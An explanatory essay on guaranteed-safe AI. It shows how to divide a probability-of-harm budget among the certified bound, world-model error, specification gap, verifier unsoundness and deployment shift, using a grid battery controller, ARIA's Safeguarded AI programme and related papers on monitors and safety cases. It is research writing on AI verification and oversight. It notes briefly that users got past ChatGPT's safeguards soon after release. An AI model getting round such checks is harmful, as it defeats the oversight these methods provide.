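# Dividing a guaranteed-safe AI error budget among world model, specification, verifier and deployment shift

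## The guarantee, its three components and the errors outside the proof

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a system comes with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee bounds how likely the system is to do something unacceptable, and outsiders can check how the bound was produced. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. The position paper has seventeen authors, including the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

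They criticize current practice because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated over several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They would like AI to develop as bridge building did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

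A mathematical proof can give a guarantee that testing cannot, but only if its assumptions hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification with "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot yet give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Most of the difficulty lies in those assumptions. A bound on real-world harm has to include the chance that they fail, which the proof does not cover.

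### What the three components do

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. In the formal definition, it takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI then observes. It returns a set because some uncertain outcomes can't be given defensible probabilities, a problem known as Knightian uncertainty. For instance, nobody can say how likely households are to change their habits under a new electricity tariff, but the modeller can list the possible responses and require safety under every one of them.

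The safety specification is the formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of world model and policy, where a policy is the rule the AI uses to choose its actions. The value might be the probability that the policy causes an outage in that model.

The verifier is the procedure that computes or estimates this value and certifies the result. Ideally it produces a proof certificate that a program of a few hundred lines can check, so even a large, untrusted AI can search for the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each component on a scale of strength. An error budget needs one of the stronger grades of verifier, which gives a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification.

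The verifier receives a policy and a world model, so whatever it proves is about those two and the specification, not the real world. Under the definition, the specification should also encode the risks that society is willing to run, preferably after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. The verifier doesn't establish either of these things, so people have to meet both requirements by other means, such as audits and measurements.

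Critics can object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then weakens to match. They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI reliably carrying out complicated plans, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough to model. This second reply is probably weaker than it looks, because an AI's ability to predict the world doesn't give anyone a model they can audit. Their last reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and with a world model those beliefs are at least written down. That is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions, but it doesn't show that the resulting bound is small.

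### A battery controller and its budget

For example, an AI controller might plan when the batteries on an electricity grid charge and when they feed power back. It makes 1,000 such plans per deployment period, and the probability of any harmful outage over the whole period must be at most 0.001. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, lists power dispatch as a candidate application and notes that storage and renewable supply make it especially complex.

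The world model here covers demand, solar output, the batteries and the lines between them. The specification lists the forbidden events, such as an overloaded line or a district without power for more than five minutes. The controller acts on a plan only when the verifier has certified it. Four errors can still lead to a harmful outage.

World-model error is the difference between the model and the real process as it was at certification. Suppose the engineers fitted the demand model to several mild winters, so it underestimates the evening peak on a very cold day. The controller empties the batteries at five o'clock, the peak comes at six, and part of the city loses power, even though the proof was valid for the lower demand in the model.

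A specification gap is harmful behaviour that the formal specification permits. The engineers who wrote the five-minute rule were thinking of long blackouts, so a plan that causes a dozen one-minute interruptions in an afternoon breaks no rule, even though each one might stop the pumps at a waterworks. The world model may have predicted these interruptions correctly, but the specification doesn't count them as outages.

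Verifier unsoundness occurs when the verifier certifies a claim that is false relative to the world model. For example, a rounding bug in the checker could make it accept a proof that a power line stays within its limit when, under the model's equations, the line exceeds it. An engineer could discover this error by redoing the calculation with a correct tool, without looking at the grid.

Deployment shift is the difference between the real process at certification and the real process in use. If a bus company connects a depot full of fast chargers three months after certification, a demand model that was accurate when certified will be wrong. The certification date separates deployment shift from world-model error. Measurements taken before that date can expose a demand model that was already wrong, but not the effect of a depot that did not yet exist. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers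 to assume that such shifts will occur, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

The budget needs a fifth line because the certificate may allow some violations. Demand and sunshine are random even in a perfect model, so the verifier can often show only that an outage is very unlikely. The certified bound is the maximum probability of violation that the certificate allows. It is zero if the verifier proves that no violation is possible in the model. Otherwise, it uses up part of the 0.001 even if the other four lines are zero.

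With nothing yet to favour one line over another, an equal split gives each of them 0.0002:

| Line of the budget | Where the mismatch lies | Provisional share |
|---|---|---|
| Certified bound | No mismatch; the certificate itself allows this much | 0.0002 |
| World-model error | The model and the real grid at certification | 0.0002 |
| Specification gap | The written rules and what people would count as harm | 0.0002 |
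| Verifier unsoundness | The verifier's verdict and the world model | 0.0002 |
| Deployment shift | The grid at certification and the grid in use | 0.0002 |
| Total | | 0.001 |

The numbers are illustrative. No regulator set the total, and the split is not based on measurements. To give a sense of scale, a share of 0.0002 spread evenly over 1,000 plans comes to one harmful outage in five million plans. Adding the shares relies on the union bound, under which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This assumes that each line has a probability, and it is not obvious that all five do.

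### Frequency, credence and confidence level

Engineers and statisticians use the same decimals for three different quantities, and an error budget that confuses them will look more reliable than it is.

A frequency is the fraction of repeated trials in which something happens. If demand exceeds the forecast by more than 10% on 3 evenings out of 1,000, the frequency is 0.003, and anyone with the records can check it.

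A credence is a degree of belief in a claim that is either true or false. Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.98 that the proof checker contains no soundness bug. The remaining 0.02 is the engineer's credence that there is such a bug, not a prediction that the checker will go wrong on 20 of the 1,000 plans. A bug might corrupt the check for every plan of a certain kind, or it might sit in a branch of the code that no plan reaches. Another engineer with the same evidence could reasonably have a credence of 0.9.

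The difference already matters in a footnote where Dalrymple and colleagues use a symbol for error outside the proof. They suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a policy that is provably safe in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For the grid controller, if each plan counts as one step and the world model's share is 0.0002, ε has to be about 0.0000002.

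If ε is a frequency, it is the rate of harmful surprises from the grid, which would reasonably accumulate over 1,000 plans. But ε might instead express doubt about whether the demand model has the right structure. If the structure is wrong for the first plan, it is still wrong for the thousandth, so the exponent counts the same doubt a thousand times. The paper refers only to having "reason to believe" that the error probability is at most ε, which fits either reading, and does not explain how to arrive at a value for ε.

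Even the certified bound can combine frequencies with credences, because the framework lets engineers use a distribution over several world models instead of a single one, with more weight on the models they find more credible. The verifier then computes the violation probability from how often the outage happens within each model (a frequency) and how much weight each model received (a credence).

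Finally, a confidence level is a property of a statistical procedure. A procedure for bounding a failure rate has a 95% confidence level if, over many uses, at least 95% of the bounds it gives are true. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and infer that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles.

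That "probably" can be quantified if we assume that failures arrive independently and at a constant rate. A vehicle that fails once per million miles on average then has a chance of e⁻¹, about 37%, of a clean first million, so the clean record supports the bound of one in a million with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same record supports a bound of about three in a million, and a tester who wants one in a million at that level has to drive roughly three million clean miles. These figures hold only while conditions stay the same. The paper adds that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and the inference would then no longer hold.

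A 95% confidence level means that the procedure may give a false bound in 5% of its uses. It is neither a frequency of accidents nor a credence of 0.95 that this particular vehicle meets the bound. Deriving that credence would take a prior opinion about the vehicle, which the million miles do not supply. For the battery controller, a 5% error rate is fifty times the entire budget of 0.001, so an engineer who enters "0.0002, with 95% confidence" on one line cannot ignore the 5%.

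### Where the ARIA programme stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, is putting £59m into Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas. The original plan resembled the battery controller. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep an autonomous system within agreed limits. Its main task would be to prove that the system meets its specification, such as an upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences. He planned to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, and his first example was balancing electricity grids.

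In November 2025 the programme changed direction. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund would probably arrive without its help. ARIA therefore stopped selecting a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed, and expanded its mathematical toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other fields. Dalrymple favoured demonstrating the toolkit first with a formally verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure, including power grids.

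ARIA later dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, the strand that would have included a battery controller. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and version 2.0 of the programme thesis followed in May 2026.

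The new thesis, which Ammann sets out in *Safeguarded AI*, aims for an open-source toolkit that lets fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work at a speed and scale that human teams cannot reach. She moves £18m from machine learning to this tooling and considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. Applications start with cybersecurity, and energy dispatch remains a possible domain once the tools have matured. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* page shows rolling funding open for the cybersecurity track.

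Neither version of the thesis divides a total risk among components. Dalrymple asks for a bound on the probability of harm and wants teams of humans to audit the mathematical models so that these can serve as the "root of trust" for certification, but he sets aside no part of that bound for a wrong model that passes the audit. Ammann is more explicit about the weak points. She writes that as verification scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, and that a stored theorem is true only "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". She also wants monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs. Her remarks touch on all four errors outside the proof, but she doesn't quantify any of them.

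## Deriving one harm bound from the separate errors

The entries in an error budget add up to a bound on real harm only if each is a definite quantity and together they cover every way an outage can happen. We can check this for the battery controller using three probability distributions over everything that could happen on the grid in one deployment period, with the same controller running in each.

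Let M, C and D be probability distributions over courses of events. M is the distribution in the world model, C is the distribution for the real grid if conditions stayed as they were on the day of certification, and D is the distribution for the real grid during deployment. Let B be the event that the controller violates the formal specification at least once in the period, and H the event that it causes at least one harmful outage. Then M(B) is the probability of a violation in the model, and D(H) is the probability of real harm, which must be at most 0.001. Both events cover the whole period, so their probabilities don't need to be multiplied by the 1,000 plans.

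### From the model to the real grid

A period with a harmful outage either contains a violation of the specification or it doesn't. Periods with both can't be more likely than periods with a violation, so

D(H) ≤ D(B) + D(H without B)

The last term is the specification gap: the probability that the controller keeps every rule for the whole period and still causes harm.

Nobody can observe D(B) before deployment, whereas the verifier can put a limit on M(B). Adding and subtracting C(B) connects the two:

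D(B) = M(B) + [C(B) − M(B)] + [D(B) − C(B)]

Either bracket can be negative, for instance if the model is too pessimistic about demand. Taking the size of each bracket and ignoring its sign gives an upper bound:

D(B) ≤ M(B) + |C(B) − M(B)| + |D(B) − C(B)|

The first gap is the world-model error and the second is the deployment shift. Both concern only B, so the demand model can be badly wrong about summer nights without adding to the bound, as long as the mistake doesn't change how likely a violation is.

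Finally, a sound certificate guarantees that M(B) is at most the certified bound, which we can call β. Putting the pieces together:

D(H) ≤ β + |C(B) − M(B)| + |D(B) − C(B)| + D(H without B)

For example, suppose β is 0.0002 and the model's actual violation probability is 0.0001. On the real grid, the violation probability is 0.00025 at certification and 0.0004 in deployment, and the specification gap is 0.0002. The bound is 0.0002 + 0.00015 + 0.00015 + 0.0002 = 0.0007. The real probability of harm is at most 0.0004 + 0.0002 = 0.0006, so the bound overstates the risk by at least 0.0001 even in this simple case.

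In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a world model can return a set of distributions. M(B) is then the highest probability that any of them gives to a violation, and the world-model error is the gap between C(B) and the nearest of those probabilities. If the real grid at certification is in the set, this error is zero. Widening the model therefore moves risk from the world-model line, where engineers have to estimate it, to the certified bound, where the verifier can compute it. It also makes β larger, and a very cautious model may leave no plan that the verifier can certify.

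### The date of each measurement

World-model error is the gap between the model and C, and deployment shift is the gap between C and deployment, so the engineers have to use the same date for C in both measurements. If they instead compare the model with some months of operating data, they are estimating |D(B) − M(B)|, which already includes the shift. In the example this gap is 0.0003. Entering it as world-model error and adding another 0.00015 for shift counts the shift twice and raises the total from 0.0007 to 0.00085. The bound is still true, but the calculated total could exceed the budget for a controller that actually meets it.

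The sum can also omit an error, which is worse because the total may then be too small. For example, if the engineers test the demand model on data that end in March and measure shift against a baseline they record in September, neither figure accounts for a factory that opens in June.

Using the single gap |D(B) − M(B)| would avoid both mistakes. This gap is never larger than the sum of the two separate gaps, but nobody can measure it before deployment.

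The specification gap has a dating problem of its own, because the term in the bound is D(H without B), measured in deployment. Before deployment the engineers can only estimate C(H without B), perhaps by going through old fault records and asking which permitted interruptions did damage. That estimate needs a correction for shift:

D(H without B) ≤ C(H without B) + |D(H without B) − C(H without B)|

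The budget's existing shift line doesn't cover this correction, since it only concerns violations of the specification. For example, a clinic might open after certification with dialysis machines that have no backup battery. The clinic would add almost nothing to demand, and outages of more than five minutes would stay as rare as before, so |D(B) − C(B)| would be close to zero. But one-minute interruptions, which the rules permit, could now injure patients, and an operator who only monitors rule violations would see no change. If the estimate comes from simulations instead of fault records, it needs a further correction for world-model error, and a grid model that contains no clinics can't supply the estimate.

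A single share of the budget, set by the total variation distance between C and D, can cover both shift corrections. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probability under C and its probability under D. B and "H without B" can't both occur in the same period, so their combined probability can rise by at most this distance. But the distance reflects every change on the grid, including harmless ones. If a new bus depot raised demand every night, some demand records that were almost impossible before would become almost certain. The distance would then be close to 1, even if outages became no more likely.

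### Adding the verifier's error

The inequality's four terms omit one of the budget's five lines, verifier unsoundness, which can't enter in the same way as the others. "M(B) is at most 0.0002" is a mathematical claim about a fixed controller and a fixed model, so it is either true or false for the whole period. If a rounding bug made the verifier accept a false proof, M(B) might be 0.0003 or 0.9, and there would be no way to tell which from the certificate.

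What an engineer can have is a credence, u, that the certificate is false. Write F for the total of the four terms in the inequality. If the certificate is true, the probability of harm is at most F. If it's false, the only safe assumption is that harm could be certain. Her overall credence in a harmful outage, P(H), is therefore limited by

P(H) ≤ (1 − u) × F + u × 1 ≤ F + u

This gives the budget its fifth term and changes what the total means. F consists of frequencies and differences between frequencies, while u describes one person's doubt. They can be added because someone who knows how frequently an event happens can use that frequency as her credence that it will happen next time. The total is then also a credence, and she can't convert it back into a frequency.

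Suppose 10,000 identical grids rely on the same certificate, F is 0.0008 and u is 0.0002. The engineer should expect harmful outages on at most about ten grids, which matches the budget of 0.001. That figure averages over whether the certificate is true. If it is, the expected number is at most eight, but if it's false, all 10,000 grids could have an outage. A regulator who counts eight outages has learned something about F, but can't use the count to confirm that 0.0002 was the right credence that the proof was faulty.

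A similar distinction appears in work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates the probability of safety that a claim states from confidence in the argument for the claim. It treats the degree of belief that the deployed system will be safe as a function of the two, but doesn't specify the function. By the calculation above, that degree of belief is at least their product. For the grid, a stated safety probability of 0.9992 and a confidence of 0.9998 give a minimum of about 0.999.

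Barrett and colleagues also point out that a developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. The battery engineers might likewise accept a certified bound of 0.0002 instead of zero if a much simpler checker can establish it, because a simpler checker may leave them with less doubt.

So far u covers only the certificate. But the claim that the world-model error is at most 0.0002 could also be false, even though the error itself is a difference between frequencies. Edgington (1995) observes in *The Logic of Uncertainty* that people are usually uncertain about real chances. A line of the budget may therefore need two numbers, one for the size of the error and one for the doubt about that size.

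### Adams's theorem

The budget can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. M(B) is at most 0.0002.
2. The world-model error on B is at most 0.0002.
3. The deployment shift on B is at most 0.0002.
4. The specification gap, D(H without B), is at most 0.0002.

It follows that D(H) is at most 0.0008. If the engineers aren't certain of the premises, how certain can they be of the conclusion?

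A theorem associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams states that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where a statement's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. This holds because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most the sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first established the result in 1966.

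Edgington illustrates the case of two premises with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, which stand for the probabilities of the premises. The matches overlap by at least 0.7 wherever they lie lengthwise in the box. Both premises are therefore true with probability at least 0.7, and the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

For the grid, subtracting the 0.0008 leaves 0.0002 of the budget for doubts about the four premises. An equal split allows 0.00005 for each, so the engineers need 99.995% confidence in every premise. The provisional table gave the whole 0.0002 to the verifier and treated the limits on the other errors as certain.

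Barrett and colleagues ran into this difficulty with a much less demanding target, 95% confidence in a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence. They conjecture that such levels would be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about uncertain future outcomes. One of their two methods, adding up the doubts, comes from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes it as sound but "often highly conservative".

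The summed bound is conservative partly because it assumes nothing about how the doubts are related. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), Adams and Levine deliberately don't assume independence, because they regard it as an inductive assumption about the world and want to know what logic alone guarantees. This caution suits the grid, where one team may have written both the demand model and the specification and carried the same misunderstanding into each. Adams and Levine also state a partial converse, that if an argument needs all its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties (or 1, if the sum is larger). The grid argument needs all four premises, so nobody can justify a smaller total without evidence about how the doubts are related.

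A refined version of the theorem gives redundant premises less weight. Each premise's weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group of premises that contains it and whose removal would break the argument. Suppose two proof checkers accept the certificate, and either one would be enough to establish the first premise. The argument breaks only if both are removed, so each has a weight of one half. If the doubt about each checker is 0.0002, together they add 0.0002 to the bound. This is less than the 0.0004 given by the plain sum, but no better than relying on one checker. To multiply the doubts and get 0.00000004, the engineers would need grounds for believing that the checkers fail independently, which is doubtful if both use the same arithmetic library.

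The theorem also requires the argument to be valid. Edgington notes that it doesn't have to be formally valid, as long as the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false. If Mary has a 90% chance of a higher test mark than John, and John has an 80% chance of a higher mark than Sue, then Mary must have at least a 70% chance of a higher mark than Sue. In tennis, the same percentages don't guarantee Mary any minimum chance of beating Sue, because Mary can beat John and lose to Sue even if John beats Sue.

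An error budget with no line for the specification is like the tennis case. Even if we were completely confident in the certificate, the model and the stability of the grid, we would still have no limit on how much harm the rules permit.

### A published bound with three error terms

A bound of this kind already exists for robots, vehicles and other AI systems with a physical body. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers prove a system's failure rate is below a threshold, because proving that it never fails isn't feasible for systems such as self-driving cars.

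Their starting point is the set of all scenarios, where a scenario is a complete sequence of events. A function f assigns 1 to each unsafe scenario and 0 to each safe one. Developers first use formal verification to prove that f is 0 throughout some region of scenarios. Outside the region they run n scenarios in a simulator and count the failures. Theorem 1 then says that the real failure rate outside the region is below the threshold if the following sum is:

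failure rate in the sample + sampling error + system-model error + environment-model error

Sampling error is the difference between the failure rate in the sample and the simulator's exact rate. System-model error comes from differences between the simulated AI system and the real one, and environment-model error from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. Like the derivation above, the proof adds and subtracts intermediate quantities. It first replaces the real environment with the simulated one, then replaces the real system. The system-model error is therefore the error that would show up if engineers connected the real batteries and controller to a simulated grid, which they can do in a laboratory.

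| Element of the bound in He and colleagues | Corresponding line of the grid budget |
|---|---|
| Verified region, in which f is 0 | Certified bound of zero for those scenarios |
| Failure rate in the sample plus sampling error | Certified bound for the remaining scenarios |
| System-model error | World-model error in the batteries and controller; deployment shift if their behaviour changes later |
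| Environment-model error | World-model error in demand, sunshine and customers; deployment shift if these change later |
| None | Specification gap |
| None | Verifier unsoundness |

He and colleagues include later changes to the environment in the environment-model error, so an engineer who used their theorem and added a separate line for deployment shift would count the shift twice. He and colleagues propose refitting the environment model when conditions change, which they expect to be rare because most variables stay stable for long periods. They worry more about updates to the AI system. A single update can make the system-model error huge, so they would repeat the proof after each one, and they know of no effective solution in use.

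By their comparison, verifying a larger region lowers the sampling error, because developers can concentrate their simulations on the remaining scenarios. It doesn't change either modelling error, so in the grid example the demand model is no more accurate than before.

The specification gap has no term because f is defined as true safety. But in an actual test, someone has to write the program that decides whether a scenario was safe. If that program applies the five-minute rule, it will label an afternoon with a dozen one-minute interruptions as safe, and the sample will show no failure.

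The bound has no term for verifier bugs because the theorem takes the proof for the verified region as given. Developers draw their samples only from outside that region, so a bug that wrongly placed unsafe scenarios inside it would also keep them out of the tests. Running some simulations inside the region would give developers a chance to notice such a bug. He et al. claim that their approach "comprehensively accounts for" the reliability of the simulated system, the simulated environment and the statistics. That seems fair for those three, but they don't cover everything that can go wrong.

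A method for monitoring a running system also leaves out the verifier's error. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives each assumption of a safety proof a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds, then combines these estimates into one level of confidence that the proof still applies. In tests on a simulated car and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimate matched the actual frequencies more closely than the individual monitors' estimates did. But the paper defines verification so that a verdict of "safe" is never false. If the battery engineers used this method to watch for cold evenings and new bus depots, they would still have to add their own u for the proof checker.

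## How much the sum overstates the risk, and how to divide it

If every entry in the budget is right, the total is never below the probability of harm, but it can be far above it. The engineers may then reject a battery controller whose actual risk is within the budget, or pay for evidence they don't need. The total can be too high because several errors can occur together, many errors do no harm, and each entry is a worst-case figure.

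### Errors that occur together

Each line of the budget can represent the event that its error causes an outage during the period. How much the sum overstates the risk depends on how much these events overlap. For five events of probability 0.0002, the union bound gives 0.001. If the events are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^5 = 0.0009996, so the sum is almost exact. If they always happen together, the probability is only 0.0002 and the sum is five times too high.

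Fivefold is the limit for five lines. The probability of at least one event can't be lower than that of the most likely event, and five numbers can't add up to more than five times the largest. For a sum over 1,000 plans the limit is a thousandfold:

| | Sum | If independent | If they always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lines at 0.0002 each | 0.001 | 0.0009996 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 plans at 0.000001 each | 0.001 | 0.0009995 | 0.000001 |

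Plans can easily fail together. A demand model that misses the evening peak on cold days will miss it in every plan for a cold evening. This is a good reason to define violations and outages over the whole period, as in the derivation of the sum, instead of certifying each plan and adding up 1,000 small risks.

An engineer who knows only the individual probabilities can't improve on the sum. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) show in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* that when every pair of events is known to be independent, the sum is at most 4/3 of the best possible bound. Two independent events of probability 1/2 reach this ratio, since their sum is 1 and the probability of at least one is 3/4. The gain almost vanishes for small probabilities. With five budget lines of 0.0002 each, the best bound is 0.00099984, which is 0.016% below the sum of 0.001.

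So the engineers gain almost nothing by showing that the five errors are independent. Independence helps when several safeguards must all fail for harm to occur, as with two proof checkers. Here a single error is enough to cause harm, and the total risk is noticeably lower than the sum only if the errors tend to occur in the same periods.

### Harmless errors and worst cases

The budget adds the whole credence u that the certificate is false, although a false certificate may be only slightly wrong. If the engineers could show that the probability of harm under a false certificate is at most h, the verifier's line would be u × h instead of u. With h = 0.1, the verifier's share of 0.0002 would allow a credence of 0.002 instead of 0.0002.

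This kind of overstatement has no limit like the factor of five, because h could be tiny. It is also hard to remove, because justifying h = 0.1 requires knowing what undiscovered bugs would do, and an engineer who knew that much about a bug would fix it.

The budget also counts every violation of the specification as a harmful outage. A power line that exceeds its limit by 1% for two seconds violates the specification without causing an outage.

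A common method of planning under uncertainty overstates risk in a similar way. Suppose demand forecasts for two districts have normally distributed errors, and engineers draw an ellipse that contains 95% of them. If they require the plan to work for every error inside the ellipse, they treat the remaining 5% as failures, even though many of those errors come from evenings when demand was lower than forecast. If only one district's demand can overload anything, this method requires a margin of 2.45 standard deviations, and the real risk is about 0.7%. Limiting that risk to 5% directly requires a margin of only 1.64. According to *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019), the ellipse method is in general more conservative than the union bound, which adds up the risks of the separate limits.

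Using worst-case values within individual lines also makes the sum overstate the risk. The budget ignores the sign of the world-model error and of the deployment shift, so it adds them together even when they cancel out. For example, suppose the violation probability is 0.0003 in the model, 0.0002 on the real grid at certification and 0.0003 in deployment. The model's probability matches the one in deployment, but the two lines still add 0.0001 each to the sum. The certified bound may also be well above the model's actual violation probability. Better measurements or a tighter proof can reduce these excesses one line at a time, even if we don't know how the lines are related.

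### Subtracting the overlaps

If the engineers know something about how the errors overlap, they can use it to lower the total. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists bounds for different amounts of such knowledge. It proposes three successive checks for agents built on large language models (LLMs), using the example of a robot that visits residents in a care home. The user layer compares the robot's plan with the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. The operational layer checks that the robot is certified for the conditions in the building. The functional layer prevents collisions and excessive force while the robot moves.

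In this example, the three layers fail with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. Bensalem and colleagues also assume that any two layers fail together with probability 0.02, and all three with probability 0.004. They call all these numbers illustrative.

| What the engineer knows | Calculation | Probability that all three layers work |
|---|---|---|
| Individual probabilities (B1) | 1 − 0.23 | At least 0.770 |
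| All pairwise overlaps (B2, invalid as a lower bound) | 1 − 0.23 + 0.06 | 0.830 |
| Pairwise overlaps along a tree (Hunter-Worsley) | 1 − 0.23 + 0.04 | At least 0.810 |
| All overlaps, including the triple one (B3) | 1 − 0.23 + 0.06 − 0.004 | 0.826 |
| Conditional probabilities (B4) | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 0.857 |

B1 is the union bound, stated for safety instead of failure. The Hunter-Worsley row is not in their paper.

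For three layers, B2 is an upper bound on the probability of safety, although Bensalem and colleagues present it as a lower bound. If three failures always occur together, each with probability p, the true probability of safety is 1 − p, but B2 gives 1 − 3p + 3p = 1 however large p is. In their own example, B2 gives a minimum of 0.830, but the exact value is 0.826. The difference of 0.004 is the probability that all three layers fail together.

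They warn that B2 rises as the layers share more failures, but they describe it as valid for pairwise overlaps of up to 0.077. Overlaps with the user layer can't be that large, because that layer fails only 5% of the time. If every pairwise overlap were 0.05, B2 would give 0.92, which is too high because the operational layer alone works only 90% of the time. The correct value would be 0.87.

A valid correction subtracts fewer overlaps. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) attributes it to Hunter (1976) and Worsley (1982). Draw a point for each event and connect the points with lines so that there is a path between any two, but no loops. This is a spanning tree, and with n events it has n − 1 links. Then

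P(at least one event) ≤ sum of the individual probabilities − sum of the overlaps along the tree

This works because every period in which at least one event happens is still counted at least once after the subtraction. If exactly k events happen in a period, the plain sum counts that period k times, and the tree has at most k − 1 links among those events because it has no loops. B2 instead subtracts every pair, so a period with exactly three events is counted three times and subtracted three times, which leaves it out of the total.

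Any spanning tree gives a valid bound, and the tree with the largest total overlap gives the lowest bound. A greedy method in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) can find such a tree by starting with the largest overlap and repeatedly adding the next largest, skipping any link that would close a loop. For three identical events, each with probability p, the bound is 3p − 2p = p, which is exact.

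The B4 calculation uses the chain rule, multiplying the probability that the user layer works, the probability that the operational layer works if the user layer did, and the probability that the functional layer works if both others did. This doesn't assume independence. B3 and B4 are both exact, but their results differ because their inputs describe different robots. With the individual probabilities above, a conditional probability of 0.94 for the operational layer implies that it fails together with the user layer 4.3% of the time, not 2%, so the higher figure of 0.857 isn't evidence that the chain rule gives a better certificate. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has an adequate way to estimate the conditional probabilities for LLM agents, whose steps depend on one another and whose layers may share one model.

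The battery engineers would face the same difficulty with much smaller numbers. To lower their total by 0.0001, they would have to show that two errors cause an outage together in at least one period in 10,000. If they overestimated the overlap, the bound would be false. Anyone with good evidence of a common cause would do better to remove that cause than to subtract the overlap. For a budget with five lines, the plain sum is usually the sensible choice.

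### Measured looseness

Most measurements of how loose the union bound is come from sums over time steps, where overlap can inflate the total more. Some of the clearest are for conformal prediction, which puts an error margin around a model's predictions. Engineers compare the predictions with recorded outcomes held out from training, then choose a margin wide enough to cover, say, 95% of the errors.

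The error at every step of a path must stay within that step's margin. To cover a path of T steps with 95% probability, *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) divides the permitted 5% by T and sets a margin for each step. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each recorded path a single score, its largest weighted error over all steps, and sets one limit for that score. It weights the steps because errors usually grow with time, and the last step would otherwise determine every margin.

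They compared the two methods on simulated pedestrians and on simulated F16 fighter jets pulling up to avoid the ground. Both predictors forecast motion 2.5 seconds ahead. The pedestrian data had 1,291 paths, about half used to set the margins and half to check them. The F16 data had 1,900 paths. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the data.

| Test | Steps | Target coverage | Union bound | Joint score |
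|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 95% | 99.45% | 95.58% |
| F16 altitude | 25 | 95% | 99.3% | 95.3% |

With the union bound, a pedestrian left the margins on 0.55% of paths, although the target allowed 5%, so the bound overstated the risk by a factor of about nine. For the F16, the factor was about seven. Both factors are well below their theoretical limits of 20 and 25, but far above what independent errors would give.

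Overlap explains only part of the factor of nine. Each pedestrian step needed a margin with 99.75% coverage, and with roughly 600 recorded paths the method has to use the largest recorded error as the margin. The expected failure rate per step is then about 1 in 600, instead of the 1 in 400 allowed. Over 20 steps, the total is a little over 3% instead of 5%, so overlap accounts for the remaining factor of about six.

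The joint score narrowed the margins more for pedestrians than for the F16. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to longer tails in the pedestrian errors, where a 99.75% margin is much wider than a 95% margin. If demand errors on the grid also have long tails, an unnecessarily strict target could tie up a lot of battery capacity. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also uses the joint score to get tighter bounds on whole paths, and describes the union bound over time as the naive option.

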